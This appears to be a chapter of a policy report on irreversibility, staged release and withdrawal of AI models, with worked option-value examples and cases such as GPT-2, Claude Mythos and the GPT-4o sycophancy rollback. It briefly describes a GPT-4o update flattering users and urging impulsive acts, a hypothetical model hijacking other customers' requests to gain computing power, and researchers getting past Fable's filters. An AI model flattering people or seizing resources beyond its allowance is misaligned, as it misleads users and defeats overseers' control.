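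The EU already limits authorisations to a year at a time for medicines it approves on incomplete evidence. If Makena's approval had worked this way, Covis would have had to justify a renewal soon after the failed trial, instead of selling the drug while the FDA prepared its case. But when approvals expire, a short-staffed regulator might renew everything automatically, or let a useful product lapse while people still depend on it. A yearly review would also come too late for AI models that, like Gemini 3.7 Flash, are already being phased out eight weeks after release.

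## How much should irreversibility weigh in a decision to release?

Irreversibility is a strong reason to delay a release if withdrawing the system would be hard and waiting would show whether it is harmful. It is a much weaker reason if people can discover the harm only by using the system, because the developer would learn nothing by waiting. Economists have studied this trade-off since the 1970s, first for wild land and later for factories and AI.

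### The value of keeping a choice open

Suppose a government can either preserve a forest or clear it for farming. It knows roughly what the crops would be worth, but not what the forest is worth, since some species there might carry valuable genetic information. Clearing the forest can't be undone, but if the government waits, it loses only some harvests and can still clear the forest once it knows more. A standard cost-benefit analysis compares clearing the forest now with preserving it for good. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a handbook chapter that uses this example, explains that including the option to wait for more information makes the test for clearing the forest stricter.

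*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) showed that the prospect of learning more makes an irreversible step less attractive, even to someone who cares only about the average outcome. The French economist Claude Henry, who showed the same thing that year, called the resulting shift towards caution the irreversibility effect. The extra value of waiting is called quasi-option value, or often just option value.

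Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to companies in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*. A firm that builds a factory can rarely get its money back, and it gives up the chance to wait for news about prices. Dixit and Pindyck argued that the firm should count this lost chance as part of the factory's cost, and so may be right to postpone a project even when it expects a profit.

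Waiting has this extra value only if the decision-maker will learn something useful in time. According to the OECD chapter, delay gains nothing if nobody can resolve the uncertainty. The step must also be hard to undo, and AI releases vary widely in how reversible they are. A provider can still close a hosted service, but recalling published weights is practically impossible.

### A release in two periods

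A simple example shows how much the cost of withdrawal should matter. Suppose a new AI system has a 20% chance of being harmful and would be in use for two periods. The figures are benefits to society as a whole, in millions of dollars, say:

- A harmless system yields 10 in each period.
- A harmful system loses 30 in each period.
- Withdrawing a harmful system after the first period costs *k*, which is at most 30. If *k* is 30, withdrawal costs as much as another period of harm, so the release might as well be permanent.
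- Never releasing the system yields 0.

If the developer releases the system to everyone now, the expected result in the first period is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2. By the end of that period, everyone knows whether the system is harmful. A harmless system stays in use, which adds 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average. The developer withdraws a harmful one, which subtracts 0.2*k* on average. The expected value of releasing now is therefore 2 + 8 − 0.2*k* = 10 − 0.2*k*.

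Now suppose laboratory tests would reveal whether the system is harmful by the end of the first period, without any release. A developer that waits for the results releases the system only if it is harmless, which is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. Waiting gives up the 2 that the system would have yielded in the first period but avoids the expected withdrawal cost of 0.2*k*, so the two plans break even when *k* is 10.

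If nobody can undo the release, *k* is 30 and releasing now is worth only 4. That is still better than never releasing, so a developer that considered only those two choices would release now, even though waiting is worth twice as much.

### What if only use reveals the harm?

If laboratory tests can't settle the question, a developer that waits learns nothing by the second period. Its best option then is to release the system, with an expected value of 2. Releasing now is still worth 10 − 0.2*k*, which is at least 4, so it is better than waiting even if the release is permanent.

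The developer could also start with a tenth of the users. If benefits, harms and withdrawal costs all shrink in proportion, the first period is worth 0.2. The developer then releases a harmless system to everyone, which adds 8 on average, or withdraws a harmful one, at an expected cost of 0.2 × 0.1*k* = 0.02*k*. The total is 8.2 − 0.02*k*, which is more than the 10 − 0.2*k* from starting with everyone whenever *k* exceeds 10.

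| Plan | *k* = 0 | *k* = 10 | *k* = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone now | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Wait, if tests reveal the truth | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Wait, if only use reveals the truth | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Release to a tenth of users first | 8.2 | 8 | 7.6 |

Releasing a capability on a small scale first is almost as good as having a perfect laboratory test if the capability would be hard to withdraw, but mostly delays the benefits if withdrawal would be easy.

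These figures assume that the developer learns as much from a tenth of the users as from all of them. That is plausible for a fault that shows up in one conversation in a thousand, because on a large service some of that tenth would run into it within hours. It is much less plausible for harms that appear only when nearly everyone uses a system, such as effects on how schools teach.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, makes the far less favourable assumption that the chance of discovering a harm equals the share of adoption so far. Releasing a harmful system to a tenth of users would then reveal the harm only 10% of the time. With *k* at 30, starting with a tenth would be worth about 2.7, less than the 4 from releasing to everyone at once, because the developer would usually miss the harm in a harmful system and go on to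 release it to everyone. The best first release would include two-thirds of users and be worth about 4.7.

The truth probably lies between these assumptions. Suppose a first release to a tenth of users exposes a harmful system with probability *q*, and *k* is 30. The first period is still worth 0.2, and a harmless system still adds 8 in the second. A harmful system that goes unnoticed subtracts 6 × (1 − *q*) on average, and one that the developer notices but can't withdraw subtracts 0.6*q*. The total is 2.2 + 5.4*q*, which is more than 4 if *q* is above one-third, so a small first release can be worthwhile even if it would miss a harmful system more often than not.

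### Learning in the laboratory and learning from use

Two economic studies of AI disagree about how fast society should adopt it, mainly because they assume different things about learning. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) model an economy that can adopt a new technology one sector at a time. The technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and some sectors that have adopted it may then be unable to switch back. They suggest that schools, for example, might be unable to give up chatbots even after learning that chatbots harm students. Each month without a disaster makes a future disaster less likely in the model, so society should adopt the technology slowly at first and speed up as it grows more confident.

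They also conclude that a technology that improves faster should often spread more slowly. If its harms grow with its abilities, rapid improvement makes an irreversible mistake worse. It also makes the distant future more valuable, so a short delay matters less by comparison.

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns at the same rate however many sectors use the technology. They chose this mostly for simplicity, but argue that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is in use everywhere. Gans calls this "lab learning" and also considers the case where people have to learn from use. In that case, if adoption is reversible, society should adopt AI sooner than it would if it could learn nothing. If adoption is irreversible, someone who expects AI to do more good than harm should hold back somewhat, while someone who expects the opposite may want to adopt a little to learn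 more.

The worked example shows why even a pessimist might favour a release. If the chance of harm is 30% instead of 20%, a full release loses 2 on average in the first period. But it also reveals which systems are harmless, and these add 7 on average in the second period. The total is 5 − 0.3*k*, so the release is still worthwhile if *k* is below about 16.7. Starting with a tenth of users would be better still if it revealed as much about which systems are harmless.

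How much a developer can learn before release depends on the harm. OpenAI could test in advance how much its open-weight model gpt-oss might help with biological weapons, though such tests can't prove safety. Laboratory tests would have been poor at predicting how attached people would become to GPT-4o, because the attachment grew over months of conversation. Gans likewise thinks laboratory tests teach more when they resemble the real world, as with drugs and building materials, than when people change their behaviour in response. Irreversibility is therefore a better reason to wait when the worry is a dangerous skill than when it is emotional dependence.

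### Does irreversibility always favour waiting?

Economists have found exceptions to the irreversibility effect. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, confirmed the effect for all-or-nothing choices, where someone who would wait when little information is on the way would also wait when more is on the way. But when people choose how much of something to do, expecting more information can lead them to do more or less of it.

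In one of Epstein's examples, a saver will soon learn more about the return on an investment. Money spent today can't be recovered, which is a reason to save more until then. But better information also improves the saver's prospects, which is a reason to spend more now. In Epstein's model, savers who strongly dislike risk save less, and those who mildly dislike it save more. Similarly, a society that expects much better defences against AI misuse may reasonably accept more risk in the meantime.

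Another example is a firm that has to order machines before it knows what its product will sell for, and hires workers after learning more. If workers can't easily replace machines, the prospect of better information can lead the firm to order more machines, because it could not expand without them if prices were good. Some irreversible steps, like this order, also create later choices.

Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, replied that the effect is more general than Epstein's results suggest. They defined it as a shift towards the first choice that leaves the most flexibility, and argued that it then holds for the firm too. They found two exceptions but thought them unlikely to matter much in practice.

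This dispute matters less for AI than how people get new information, because publishing a model's weights is close to all-or-nothing, and both sides accept the effect for such choices. But Epstein assumed that information arrives over time whatever the decision-maker does. If information comes only from use, a developer learns nothing by waiting, and the strongest argument for waiting no longer applies.

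### What delay costs

In the worked example, a developer that waits for test results gives up an expected gain of 2. A real developer could lose much more by waiting. If it plans to replace a model within a year, holding the model back for six months takes away half its useful life. The forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* adds that waiting can mean missing an opportunity altogether, and that waiting is better than acting now only if the later decision would be better informed or the action would do more good by then.

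Cybersecurity may offer such an opportunity. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, describes a narrow window for using the best available models to secure critical systems. If defenders don't get these models in time, attackers may find the same flaws first, and stolen data can't be recalled any more than a published model can. Pachocki treats the need for defence as the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly, though not as an excuse for recklessness. That need is a stronger argument for giving defenders early access than for releasing a model to everyone.

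Delay also achieves less if a rival will release something similar anyway. Suppose *k* is 30, tests would reveal the truth, and a rival is certain to offer everyone an identical system in the second period. The second period is then the same whatever the developer does, so releasing now is better by the 2 it yields in the first. If the rival's release is uncertain, waiting is still better unless the probability of that release is above two-thirds. A developer that cites competition should therefore say how likely the rival's release is and how soon it would come. The appeal to competition is a version of the marginal-risk argument (*Can a released model be taken back?*), and two developers could each use it to justify releasing first.

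Rivalry between states may be a reason to build a powerful model, but it is little reason to publish one. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes rival states that want military dominance, and argues that voluntary industry pauses can't change this. But it also aims to keep AI that could serve as a weapon away from terrorists, and recommends protecting the weights of the most advanced models from theft.

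### Can withholding become permanent?

The value of waiting also depends on the developer releasing the system once it proves harmless. Managers may lose interest, or a temporary ban may become permanent. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Regulatory real options* points out that governments rarely repeal regulations, and argues that option value applies to regulation too. A regulator that is unsure about a rule has some reason to wait before imposing it.

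In the worked example, if there is a 25% chance that a harmless system is never released, waiting is worth 6 instead of 8. If the chance is 50%, waiting is worth 4, no more than an irreversible release. A delay is therefore more valuable when it is easier to end. Setting a date for a new decision and agreeing beforehand on what evidence would justify release, for example, would make it easier.

The danger of withholding a model permanently seems smaller when a company decides for itself. It loses revenue every month it holds back a finished model, and it can release the model as soon as it changes its mind. A law that bans a type of system is much harder to undo, because many officials and legislators must agree to change it.

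### OpenAI's case for gradual deployment

OpenAI releases a series of gradually more capable systems and learns from each, an approach it calls iterative deployment. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* argues that a gradual transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, is better than a sudden one. A gradual transition would give people and governments time to understand the technology, adapt the economy, make rules and work out what they want "while the stakes are relatively low".

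How much irreversibility should weigh depends on how AI progresses. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) describes two views. If AGI will arrive in a sudden jump, developers should practise for that moment by treating existing systems with more caution than their abilities seem to require. OpenAI says this is why it at first held back its 2019 language model GPT-2. The company now expects continuous progress, in which each system resembles the last. On this view, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety", because the best way to make the next system safe is to study how people use the current one.

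Option value supports part of this argument. Withholding a series of weak systems avoids little harm and may leave society inexperienced when a powerful one arrives. In terms of the worked example, OpenAI believes that use reveals things that tests don't and that early mistakes do fairly little harm. Both beliefs are more likely to be true of a hosted chatbot than of open weights.

OpenAI accepts that the approach has limits. It says it may restrict a riskier system to trusted users, or release only the technologies the system has developed. According to The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles*, the company has also said it will err towards caution when in doubt and loosen restrictions as evidence grows.

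Critics think the approach puts the burden of proof in the wrong place. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected that the company's 2025 post favours releasing models unless there is overwhelming evidence of immediate danger. Iterative deployment doesn't require such a rule, because a company can believe it learns most from seeing its systems used and still refuse to release a system until it has good evidence that mistakes would be small.

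Lessons from one model also may not apply to the next. OpenAI calls insights from earlier models useful but not definitive. Pachocki writes that training runs sometimes produce surprises, and that more capable systems are harder to interpret. The company can also rely less and less on a model's written reasoning to check what the model is doing. If these trends continue, developers will learn less from each release about the next one, while mistakes become more serious.

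### The case for precaution

People who favour precaution argue that trial and error works only if society survives the errors. In 2023 an open letter called on laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and to develop shared safety protocols that would make such systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Hendrycks and colleagues compare advanced AI to nuclear, chemical and biological technologies, which can also cause mass destruction.

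With harms this large, the developer's ability to withdraw the system hardly matters. Suppose a system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of helping someone carry out an attack that does 100,000 in damage, in the same units as before. The expected loss is 100, while a harmless system yields only 20 over both periods. Even if withdrawing the system lost nothing, it would not help, because the attack happens before anyone knows there is a reason to withdraw.

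Releasing a capability to a tenth of users first may not reduce the risk of catastrophic misuse by much. The risk falls to a tenth if the attacker is equally likely to be any of the users, but determined attackers will try to be among the first, so who gets access matters more than how many people do.

The weakness of this argument is that its conclusion depends on a probability nobody can measure well. If the chance of the attack is one in a million, the expected loss falls from 100 to 0.1 and the release looks excellent. Supporters of precaution can reply that this uncertainty is a reason to wait if further research would reduce it. But a delay with no research plan and no date for a new decision doesn't meet that condition, and it may carry its own risks. The OECD chapter describes a similar problem with climate change, where governments can't recover money spent on cutting emissions but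 also can't restore a stable climate if they wait too long.

Pachocki's essay shows that precaution and iterative deployment can overlap. Pachocki calls for "extreme caution" and proposes that developers scale up their systems only as fast as their confidence in safety allows. Pachocki also doubts that any laboratory can responsibly continue at full speed for much longer, and hopes for voluntary slowdowns until the industry has shared safety standards. The essay is mainly about training more powerful systems, which can be dangerous even before anyone releases them.

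### Whose losses count?

The figures in the worked example are for society as a whole, but a developer may consider only its own gains and losses. Suppose the developer keeps all the benefits of a harmless system and bears only half the losses from a harmful one. If nobody can undo the release, the developer expects 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 15 = 5 in each period, or 10 in total. It would expect only 8 from waiting for the test results, so it releases the system now, and society's expected gain is 4 instead of the 8 it would get from waiting.

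Acemoglu and Lensman find the same problem in their model, where companies adopt a risky technology too fast because they bear only part of the damage. Taxes set separately for each sector could correct this. Where such taxes aren't practical, they suggest that a government could ban the technology only from the sectors where it could do the most harm, until the risk of a disaster is low enough.

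## What does releasing in stages achieve?

A developer that releases a capability in stages gives it to a few people first and decides before each further stage whether to continue. If it stops partway, the people who already have access may lose something, but for everyone else it is as if the capability had never been released. Staging therefore limits how many people a withdrawal would hurt. It also gives the developer time to study the model and other people time to prepare, for instance by repairing software that the model could help attackers break into. Staging is most valuable when withdrawal would be hard and the early stages reveal a lot (*How much should irreversibility weigh in a decision to release?*).

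### GPT-2 in 2019

The best-known early example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explain in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that OpenAI feared people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others in emails or automate abuse on social media. The company had trained four versions with different numbers of parameters, or individual weights, and published them from smallest to largest because larger versions generally wrote more coherent text.

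| 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI published alongside |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A paper describing all four versions |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from every version, to help people learn to detect them |
| August | 774 million | A standard contract for sharing unreleased models with researchers |
| November | 1.5 billion | A program for detecting GPT-2's writing |

OpenAI released the largest version on 5 November, as Nagel reported in *OpenAI Language Model Update* (2019). People could download each version, so OpenAI couldn't take any of them back. At each stage it was only deciding whether to release a better one.

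Between stages, OpenAI's staff watched websites and forums where people had organised disinformation or hate campaigns before. They saw some talk of misusing GPT-2, mostly from people who didn't seem to have the skills to do it, and the talk had died down by May. They found no working tools for misuse. But Solaiman and colleagues admit that this monitoring can't rule out misuse by governments or sophisticated criminals, and they knew several governments had experimented with language models.

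OpenAI also gave four universities and institutes early access to the larger versions of GPT-2. They could use the model only for agreed research, and had to update OpenAI every four weeks and show it their papers 30 days before submitting them. OpenAI could block a paper on safety grounds. Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing out of 10. The average was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million one and 6.91 for the largest. According to OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release*, the small last increase made the company more willing to release the largest version. A centre on extremism at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could train GPT-2 to write propaganda for their cause. OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95% of the largest version's texts, which the company thought was too low a rate for anyone to rely on the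 detector alone.

Other groups had replicated GPT-2 well before the last stage. OpenAI had spoken to more than five of them by August, according to its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*. That month Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, in *OpenGPT-2*, published a replica of the largest version, so OpenAI's delay kept a model of that size from the public for about six months rather than nine. Two master's students with no experience of language modelling had done most of the work on the replica, and the computing would have cost about $50,000. By November other developers had released even larger models, but OpenAI kept to its plan so that the field would have one complete example of a staged release.

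It is hard to say whether the staging prevented any harm. OpenAI saw no strong evidence of misuse, but it might have seen none even if it had published everything in February. Oren Etzioni, whose institute had staged the release of a similar model, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the intent but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, replied in effect that the field would need examples of how to handle risky research and had to start making some. The GPT-2 release is a good example of how to run a staged release, but the model was probably too weak to show whether staging works.

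### From fully closed to fully open

Irene Solaiman, who led the GPT-2 report, later moved to Hugging Face and set out a scale of release. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, distinguishes six levels:

| Level | What outsiders get | Example, as first released |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or only an announcement | Google's image generator Imagen |
| Staged | More access over time | GPT-2 |
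| Hosted | A website or app where they can enter requests | The image generator Midjourney |
| API | A connection for their own software, sometimes with fine-tuning | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not everything used to make them | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Weights, training data, code and documentation | BLOOM, built by a global research group |

A more open release lets outsiders study and audit a system more thoroughly but gives the developer less control over its risks. "Staged" fits awkwardly on the scale because it is a way of moving between levels. At most of the levels, a developer can also choose who uses the system. Solaiman calls this gating and warns that it is unreliable for downloads because researchers share files with one another.

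OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages by publishing larger and larger versions. A developer can also release a single model in stages by widening the group of users, loosening the safeguards, or moving from hosting the model to publishing its weights.

### Mythos for partners, Fable for the public

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it did not release the model to the public because the model was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Instead, it gave access to members of a new programme, Project Glasswing. Anthropic (2026) named eleven outside organisations as launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access, according to The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic announces Project Glasswing*. The partners were to use the model for defence, and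 Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits. It also gave $4 million to groups that work on open-source security.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by early June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical, and Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations. That averages about 200 serious flaws per original partner in two months. This suggests that the stage provided useful time to prepare, though the flaws must be fixed before finding them protects anyone.

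On 9 June Anthropic released the next version as two models, Mythos 5 for partners and the more heavily safeguarded Fable 5 for everyone. Fable's safeguards covered biology as well as cybersecurity, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In the month before launch, Anthropic had moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on these safeguards. It also set the filters to block many requests it knew were probably harmless, so that a small failure would be less likely to expose anything dangerous. This gave the public most of the model's abilities while limiting its full hacking skills to vetted users. Three days later, a government order took both models offline.

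Project Glasswing now has three tiers, and security teams can apply for the one that suits their work. mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*, a third-party guide, lists two further routes to the current version, Mythos 5.1: a verification programme for people who defend computer systems, and a scheme for life-science researchers that Anthropic runs with the US government. OpenAI's Daybreak programme works similarly.

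### Hosting first, weights later

A developer can host a model before publishing its weights, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. According to Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.ai, selected security partners first tested the model in controlled settings, other users then got access through the API, and Z.ai published the weights last. Their framework allows models with broadly acceptable risks to go straight to open weights, recommends restricted or staged release for models whose risks are tolerable only with extra precautions, and calls for withholding models that cross a red line.

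The most detailed version of the proposal is in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, published in July 2026 by Thinking Machines, a developer founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati. The company suggests starting with defenders, who would use the hosted model to find and fix weaknesses. Vetted defenders could then fine-tune the model to build protective tools, and vetted safety researchers could examine its inner workings. The public would get monitored access before anyone could download the weights.

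The main advantage of releasing in stages is that the developer sees the model in use before taking the one step it can't undo. Hosted fine-tuning is especially informative because people can change the model's behaviour while the developer can still see what they do. Thinking Machines sells such a service, so it has a commercial interest in this stage, but the reasoning doesn't depend on that.

A hosted stage still can't show everything that will happen after the weights are released, because people who plan to misuse a model have good reason to wait until the developer can no longer monitor them. The developer therefore also has to test the model with its safeguards removed. Thinking Machines did this before publishing its Inkling models and concluded that they added no material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

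### Are the first users like the later ones?

Developers usually choose their first users for their trustworthiness, so those users' behavior is a poor guide to the public's. Glasswing's partners could show how good Mythos was at finding flaws, but not how well Fable's filters would withstand millions of users, because the partners' model had fewer filters. Anthropic had other people test Fable's filters, but researchers at Amazon, itself a launch partner, still found a way past them within days of the public release.

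The GPT-2 stages had a different weakness, because the users were already the general public but the model kept changing. Cornell's credibility scores, for example, rose much more from the 355-million to the 774-million version than from there to the largest, so people who had seen only the two smaller versions might have expected a bigger final jump than there was.

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes that a neutral board, rather than the developer, choose who gets early access. A board could pick a wider range of users and reassure outside auditors that they wouldn't lose access for reporting unflattering findings. This would improve the sample of early users, but no board would knowingly admit criminals, so misuse would remain hard to observe before a wide release.

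### Will the harm show up in time?

An early stage may include too few users to reveal a rare harm. Suppose a model seriously harms one user in 10,000 each month. A stage with 1,000 users that lasts two months has only an 18% chance of including even one case. To have a 95% chance, the developer would need about 30,000 user-months, such as 10,000 users for three months. If the developer then released the model to 10 million people, about 1,000 of them would be harmed every month.

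Adding users doesn't reveal a harm sooner if the harm takes time to develop. If people become dependent on a chatbot only after six months, a two-month stage will miss the dependence however many users take part. Solaiman thinks substantial research on a model's social effects takes at least several weeks and sometimes years. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks, and nine weeks passed between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of Fable 5. Those periods may be long enough to find security flaws, but not to learn how a model changes the way people work or form relationships.

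The model becomes outdated during longer stages. Thinking Machines wants stages to move quickly enough for the lessons to remain useful to defenders. This is easier if a stage is meant for preparation, because partners can start repairing software on the first day, whether or not anyone has misused the model.

### Will anyone stop?

A staged release differs from a slow full release only if the developer is willing to stop. In August 2019 OpenAI said that misuse of the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, or a finding from one of its partners, could change its plan to publish the largest version. In the same post, it reported that 72% of one group of readers had found GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. OpenAI said such results made it more cautious, but it published the 774-million-parameter version anyway. That may have been the right decision,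 but OpenAI had never said what finding would be bad enough to stop it. Thinking Machines acknowledges the same gap in its own proposal and plans to publish stop conditions later.

Developers sometimes postpone a release. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI delayed gpt-oss, its first open-weight model since GPT-2, citing safety concerns, as Özcan and colleagues describe. It released the model that August. Delays can be commercially awkward. VentureBeat's *Mira Murati says her startup Thinking Machines will release new product* called a rival's announcement of its own open-source plans "well-timed" because it followed OpenAI's delay. But nobody outside OpenAI had built anything on gpt-oss yet, so nobody lost anything they were already using.

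There seems to be no clear case of a developer withdrawing a model from a group because of problems found at that stage. This could mean that no stage has revealed a serious enough problem, or that developers quietly removed individual users instead. It could also mean that a staged release is hard to halt or reverse. Each new group comes to rely on the model and will resist losing it, and a published timetable leads everyone else to expect access.

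Some evidence suggests that staged releases widen access more easily than they narrow it. OpenAI finished its GPT-2 release schedule partly for the sake of finishing it. Anthropic's changes to Glasswing have mostly let more people in, and when it introduced the three tiers, it moved existing members into the Specialized Access tier instead of ending their access.

The government's order against Mythos 5 shows that partners can lose access they have already been given. All the partners lost the model at once, and only American organisations got it back in late June. By September, according to mythos.one, access to Mythos 5.1 was still limited to organisations in the United States. Foreign partners evidently could not insist on getting the model back. But the government forced their removal, so the case is weak evidence of whether a developer would do the same by choice.

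A developer can make access easier to withdraw by setting the terms on which it grants it. OpenAI's contract with its GPT-2 research partners ended automatically when the evaluation period did, so the partners never had reason to think of the model as theirs. It also helps to announce a condition for release instead of a date. *Inkling* (Willison, 2026) notes that Thinking Machines promised to release the weights of its smaller model, Inkling-Small, only once testing was complete. The tests went well and the weights came out about two weeks later, but a longer wait would not have broken the promise.

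### Leaks and copies

Staging also depends on keeping the model from people outside the chosen group. This has failed badly with weights. Stability AI planned to host its image generator Stable Diffusion before publishing the weights, but someone leaked them 12 days after the hosted stage began, according to Solaiman. Meta's LLaMA leaked within a week of its release to approved researchers. Such a leak takes a model straight to the stage that nobody can reverse, when the developer knows least about it. GPT-2 is a more encouraging example, because OpenAI shared unreleased versions with partners and no public copy of the largest had appeared by the time of OpenAI's August post.

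Hosted models leak less completely than models whose weights are shared. A partner can lend someone a password or share a screen, but the developer can close the account once it notices. Rivals can also use false accounts to distil the model, which means training their own model on its outputs.

Even if nothing leaks, a competitor can end a stage by releasing something similar. The Brown students did this to OpenAI in 2019. In August 2026, four months after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which roughly matched Mythos 5 at finding flaws, though not at exploiting them. A stage planned to last a year will probably end sooner.

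### Who has to wait?

Critics object that staged release favours organisations that are already powerful. Solaiman points out that a developer that decides who may use a model keeps making decisions that concentrate power. Ten of Glasswing's eleven outside launch partners were large American companies. Some sell security products and may be able to improve them with a model that smaller competitors can't get. A regional bank faces the same attackers as JPMorganChase but had to wait for access, and a bank outside the United States may still be waiting.

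Supporters of restricted access reply that someone has to get the model first, and that it should be whoever can protect the most people. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, thought the industry needed time to prepare. When Microsoft or the Linux Foundation's projects fix a flaw, everyone who installs the update benefits. Releasing the model to everyone at once would have been more equal, but it would have given defenders no head start on attackers.

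This reply is convincing for widely used software, but much less so for the systems that a hospital or a small government runs on its own. Their staff have to find the flaws themselves, because updates from companies like Microsoft don't cover those systems. Limiting access by country is also harder to defend on these grounds, since a hospital in Brazil needs protection as much as one in Texas. A developer could meet part of the objection by reserving places for organisations with few resources and paying for the help they need. Anthropic has taken a step in that direction with its $4 million for open-source security, though it set aside up to $100 million in credits for Glasswing's members.

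## How can a deployment be built so that it can be undone?

A developer can make withdrawal easier by planning for it before release. It can keep an older version ready, build features that it can switch off separately, and tell users how long they can count on a service. Some of these measures have worked in practice, while others are only proposals. None of them can recall published weights, so they apply almost entirely to hosted models.

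### Two quick withdrawals

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and removed it in under a week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The updated model flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation. This quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

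A small trial can miss a fault that users enjoy. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main training signal that had kept flattery in check. None of its pre-release tests measured flattery specifically, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the favourable numbers, a decision it later called wrong.

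The rollback was easy because people had used the update for only a few days and the previous version was ready to run. Nobody had to move data or rewrite software. Status quo bias also favoured the rollback, because OpenAI was restoring the GPT-4o people were used to. The same bias worked against OpenAI when it removed GPT-4o altogether that August.

In 2024, Google paused only Gemini's generation of images of people and kept the rest of Gemini in service. Morris (2024) reported the pause on 22 February, about three weeks after the image generator launched, in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*. Raghavan (2024) explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that Google had tuned the generator to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range made no sense. The generator produced inaccurate pictures of historical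 figures and refused some harmless requests.

Google took about six months to restore Gemini's ability to generate images of people. In late August 2024, Google's *New in Gemini* announced that the feature would return over the following days with a new image model, first for paying subscribers and in English. The new version would not make photorealistic pictures of identifiable people or any pictures of children. A separate switch let Google remove the faulty feature quickly but did not speed up the repair.

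### Planning the response

O'Brien and colleagues describe four steps for restricting or withdrawing a dangerous model, which they adapted from the way companies respond to cyberattacks.

1. **Preparation.** The developer works out how the model could cause serious harm and what evidence should trigger a response. It writes a plan that names who decides, trains staff to use it, and agrees fallbacks with customers whose work is critical to safety.
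2. **Monitoring.** It keeps testing the released model, watches prompts and outputs for warning signs, and collects reports from users and outside researchers. Staff separate real incidents from false alarms.
3. **Execution.** It alerts the relevant authorities, contains the damage and then repairs the cause. Closing one account might contain a case of misuse in minutes, while changing the model could take much longer.
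4. **Recovery.** It decides whether the model can return, ideally after outsiders have tested the repair. It also informs customers, considers refunds and investigates why its earlier checks failed.

For biological weapons, one trigger might be proof that someone had used the model to design a dangerous new pathogen. The developer would call an emergency meeting, keep the model running only for approved safety-critical customers, and move everyone else to the previous model until it had fixed the problem.

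A plan also has to work when the people in charge are unavailable. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' hypothetical cases, a model starts hijacking other customers' requests at one in the morning to gain more computing power. An automatic limit cuts off most customers once more than 3% of the replies get bad ratings. By five o'clock the security team has concluded that someone or something has hacked the service. The chief executive is asleep, so the team leader shuts the model down without further permission. Toyota similarly let anyone on its production line stop the line by pulling a cord.

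OpenAI's rollback followed roughly the same order, with a quick change to contain the problem, a slower repair and then a public review. But no developer appears to have tested the whole plan on a model that was both dangerous and hard to replace.

### Why might a company ignore its own plan?

O'Brien and colleagues expect commercial harm to be a major obstacle to withdrawing a model. A shutdown can break customers' applications, and some customers will move to a competitor and stay there. If the developer has promised a minimum level of service, it may also owe customers money. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that contracts allow for emergency withdrawals, so that a developer does not feel pressure to bring back a dangerous model to meet its obligations.

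The decision to withdraw a model is harder when rivals keep selling similar ones, because the company that withdraws loses business without making the public much safer. Developers could share what they know about a fault and agree on a common response, though they would need to avoid breaking competition law.

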